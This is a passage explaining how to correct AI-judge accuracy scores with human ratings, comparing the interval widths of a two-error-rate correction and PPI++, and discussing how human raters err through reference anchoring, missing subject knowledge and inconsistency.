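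A corrected score needs more ratings than people might expect. In one example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and about 200 rated answers are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the judge also accepts 30% of all the answers in that example, so the estimated share of right answers is zero, and the interval is narrower because it can't extend below zero. If half the answers were right, their margin formula would give an interval about 18 points wide for the same 200 ratings.

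Fiedler also tested another correction, PPI++ (from "prediction-powered inference"). It takes the share of right answers in the human-rated sample and adjusts it based on the difference between the judge's acceptance rate on all the answers and its rate on the sample. The table shows the approximate margins for the two invented languages if people rate 200 random answers in each and the judge grades a very large number.

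| Method | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Correction with the two error rates | ±3.4 points | ±6.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.0 points | ±4.8 points |

In language B, correcting the judge's score with the formula is no more precise than using the 200 human ratings alone. PPI++ does better, and in Fiedler's simulations it was also more stable with weak judges. But it requires people to rate answers from every system the developer wants to compare.

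Collecting human ratings may still be affordable. The ratings for *CUS-QA* took 106 hours at about €12 an hour, or roughly €1,300. Specialists such as dermatologists would cost far more.

### What goes wrong with human raters

Lee, Zeng and colleagues treat human verdicts as the truth and assume that raters either agree or have a fixed way of settling disagreements. If the raters make mistakes, the corrected score will reflect those mistakes.

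Showing raters the reference answer first can cause mistakes. The raters for *CUS-QA* decided whether an answer was correct given the reference. A rater who has just read "Karel IV." may only compare that name with the one in the answer, as a text-only judge does. If the reference is wrong, the rater and the judge may make the same mistake, which would count as agreement. Raters could instead grade from the image and reliable sources, then see the reference and record whether they change their minds. This takes longer, but it would help find faulty references.

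*SciVisAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents that draw scientific data, gave 12 experts everything the judge received, including a correct image for comparison. This fairly tests how well a judge applies its instructions, but the experts had no independent way to check the correct image. The study covers only 21 cases. The best judge depended on the measure, with Gemini 3.1 Pro having the highest correlation with the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 giving scores closest to theirs.

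Raters may also know the language but not the subject. A Czech speaker who has never seen the castle may accept the wrong king because the answer sounds plausible, and two such speakers would agree on the wrong grade. Raters therefore need permission to look things up and to answer "I can't tell". Local experience alone may not be enough. For *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026), two Indonesians who had each lived in several provinces rated the quality of questions about Indonesian culture. Their kappa averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.35 to 0.75 across question types.

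Coherence causes a different problem, because people can understand an answer and still disagree about how well it reads. On Slovak picture questions in *CUS-QA*, the raters' kappa was 0.90 for correctness but 0.66 for coherence. Raters can first discuss a few practice answers and agree, for example, on whether a colloquial word ending counts as a fault. They should still rate the real sample separately, so that their agreement reflects how clear the standard is.

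People also sometimes change their own ratings. In the drug discovery study, raters who received the same question twice, knowingly or not, gave the same rating 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. Repeating some answers in the sample shows how much of the disagreement between two people could come from this inconsistency. If raters often change their own coherence scores, the developer should clarify the instructions before concluding that the judge's grades are wrong because they differ from the raters'.
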